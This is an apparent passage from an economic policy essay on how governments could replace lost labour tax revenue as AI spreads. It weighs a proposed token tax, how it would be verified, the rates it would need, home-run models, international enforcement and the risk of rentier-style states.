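Fast growth could make up for the lost tax revenue. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that wages are high today because human labour is scarce. If machines could do everything workers do, employers would have no reason to pay a worker more than a machine costs. In one of his scenarios, AI can do all work within 20 years and wages collapse before then, but the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. At that rate output doubles in just over four years, so a government that collected half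 as much from each dollar of output would have its old revenue back in that time. Korinek concludes that a small share of the extra output could compensate workers.

This result comes from a model, and in another of his scenarios some tasks always remain for people and wages keep rising. The worst case for tax revenue lies in between, where AI is just good enough to replace workers but adds little to output.

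### Labour's share of American income

American employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. If one percentage point of American income, about $330 billion, moved from wages taxed at 30% to profits taxed at 15%, the government would lose about $50 billion a year.

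Very little of the fall can yet be attributed to AI. Most of it happened before ChatGPT, and economists usually blame older automation, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the latest drop resembles those after earlier recessions, though it does not test for AI's effect. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent gains in productivity mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

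Part of the fall is an accounting effect. Many doctors, lawyers and financiers own their firms and take their pay as profit, which lowers their taxes. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this, according to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, finds no decline since ChatGPT's release after correcting the figures for the recent surge in customs duties, among other things.

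S&P Global (2026) disagrees and names AI as a leading cause since the pandemic. Its best argument is more about building AI than using it, since companies are spending heavily on data centres and most of the returns go to shareholders. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis adds that AI may already be holding down pay in some well-paid jobs, such as programming, even where people still find work.

Governments in rich countries have not run short of tax revenue so far. The OECD average reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024.

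### How a token tax would work

Irwin and colleagues want governments to prepare a token tax, a percentage charge on the AI output that companies sell. Many AI companies already bill by the token. With a 10% tax, an AI company would owe the government $0.10 on a customer's $1 bill.

The AI company would pay the tax, but the owner of the data centre would count the tokens and report the tax due. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses. Someone other than the AI company has to count the tokens because the company has a reason to overstate the number to its customers and understate it to the tax office. It could divide the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly use a cheaper model, or hide the tokens that a model produces while reasoning.

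Irwin and colleagues propose three checks, each for use when the one before it fails:

1. The data centre's owner compares the reported count with its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. The tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil.
3. The AI company shows outside auditors how the model produced its answers.

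Nobody has yet made the first two reliable, so a government that introduced the tax today would need the third, which companies would resist to protect their trade secrets. The same rules would apply to a company that owns both the model and the data centre, as Google does, but the checks would be weaker because the tax office would have no independent record.

Irwin and colleagues expect the tax to replace some lost revenue and to give a share of the proceeds to countries where people use AI but no company develops it. They have not estimated these effects, and they call for simulations of how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers, which might price out the poorest, and how much useful activity the tax would prevent. To limit the damage to innovation, they would exempt smaller AI companies and perhaps delay the tax until AI profits were very large.

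The proposal is to tax tokens rather than computing operations (FLOP) because better algorithms reduce the computing behind each answer. If a company halved the computing needed to write a web page, a FLOP tax would raise half as much, while a fixed charge per token would raise the same amount because the number of tokens would not change. But the proposed tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also halve if the company passed on its savings by halving the price.

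### The rate needed to replace income tax

Suppose a country's workers earn 100 and pay 30% in tax, so the government collects 30. AI then replaces them, and the 100 becomes profit, shared between their former employers and the AI company. If the government taxes profits at 15%, it now collects 15.

A token tax would have to raise about 17.6 to fill the gap of 15, because companies would deduct it from their taxable profits and pay about 2.6 less in profits tax. If prices and behaviour stayed the same, the rate would depend on how much the employers spent on AI:

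| Spending on AI | Token tax needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 50 | 35% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 176% |

The cheaper AI becomes, the higher the token tax rate has to be. If competition drove prices down, most of the gain would go to employers or their customers, and the token tax would not apply to it. Doubling the tax on profits to 30% would restore the revenue whatever the price of AI, as long as companies didn't move their profits abroad.

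A more basic problem is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, meaning AI that people buy for their own use. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would be buying a business input, so the token tax would raise nothing in the example above.

The exemption follows Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), which recommends taxing final AI services instead of productive investment. A tax on inputs discourages investment and can build up at each stage of production. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also treats the distinction as important and argues that the case for taxing computing hardware rests on overconfident predictions. But with the exemption, a token tax can't replace the accountants' income tax or remove AI's tax advantage over workers. A value-added tax on accounting would come closer, because it would cover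 whatever the firm sold, whether people or AI did the work.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems act for themselves and use a growing share of the economy's resources. Taxes on human consumption would then miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value income today over income later.

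### AI at home and companies abroad

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with technology that lets officials verify how owners use them. That might work for a company with a room full of AI chips. Checking would be much easier if the company rented its chips, because the data centre's owner could report the use.

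A register of AI chips would not cover gaming cards in private homes, and the tax would give people a reason to buy them. At a 35% rate, a household that spent $3,000 a year on AI services would pay $1,050 in tax. If it ran a model at home instead, the tax savings alone would cover the price of a $2,500 graphics card in under two and a half years. The household would have to accept a weaker model, at least for now.

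A token tax therefore works only if the most useful AI keeps running on specialised chips whose owners the government can identify. If Byrnes is right about gaming computers, that won't last. The government could still tax what people earned with AI at home, but it would first have to detect that income.

Companies would find it harder to avoid this tax by moving. Customers in Greece would pay the Greek rate wherever the AI company had its headquarters or its computers, much as European countries already charge value-added tax on digital services from abroad. Governments would also have less reason to undercut each other, since a lower rate would not attract data centres. But Greek officials can't easily inspect the records of a data centre in Texas. They would need help from its owner or the American government, or a credible threat to shut the company out of the Greek market.

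The United States might not help, since it has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of large digital companies, which are mostly American. In June 2025 Canada dropped such a tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

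### Rich governments that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed skilled workers built schools, and rulers who needed large armies extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government that did succeed in living off the profits of a few AI companies would lose less by ignoring everyone else.

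They compare this to "rentier states", which live on outside income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. The government can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison but wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries, where many people live comfortably with little political power.

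Researchers disagree about whether oil causes this. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that, across 113 countries, dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that becoming dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Countries with strong institutions may therefore be able to rely partly on AI revenue without losing those institutions.

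But the comparison with oil may also understate the problem. An oil monarchy still needs human soldiers and officials, while Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work that soldiers and officials do.

They describe a loss of accountability rather than capacity. They imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption, higher revenue and better services, but whose citizens have almost no influence over it. Such a state could carry out its decisions very well, so it would be closer to a despotic Leviathan than an absent one.

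The state's capacity might still suffer later. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can threaten to leave the country. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments that depend on the AI industry's money to "strike a deal" with it, which would give the industry a say in what they fund. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests another danger, that rulers who face little pressure from society will have less reason to keep building capacity. A tax office that collected most of its revenue from five companies might stop keeping good records on everyone else, and would struggle if one of the five left.

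### Countries without AI companies

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explores a worst case in which AI companies, mainly in the United States and China, take a large share of the world's income. Other countries would lose income tax as people lost their jobs, just when more people needed support. They would also find it hard to tax the companies' profits, because an AI company could register its technology in a tax haven and charge its local branches for using it, leaving them almost no profit on paper. Consumption taxes would fall hardest on the poor and raise little from people without wages.

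Suppose again that a country's workers earn 100 and pay 30 in tax. Their employers replace them with an American company's AI, which costs 40, and keep 60 as profit. With a 15% tax on profit, the country collects 9 from the employers and nothing from the American company. To recover the other 21, it would need a token tax of more than 50% that also covered businesses.

In Carvalho's scenario, these countries also depend on the supplier for much of their labour. An AI company could cause the equivalent of a nationwide strike by cutting off access. Developing countries would have little to bargain with unless they controlled something scarce, such as important minerals.

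The scenario assumes that the best AI will continue to need huge investment and secret know-how. Carvalho thought this had become less certain after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model in January 2025. If such models were good enough, every country could run its own AI. Income could still become concentrated, because the profits might go to companies that build popular services on them. Google and Facebook similarly profited more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment.

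If AI were cheap, a token tax would raise little, but a country with no AI companies of its own might still be better off. If the employers in the example ran an open-weight model on their own machines for almost nothing, they would keep nearly all of the 100 as profit, and the government would collect about 15 instead of 9. To collect as much from American AI, the country would need a token tax of at least 15% on business use, and the US government would have to tolerate it.
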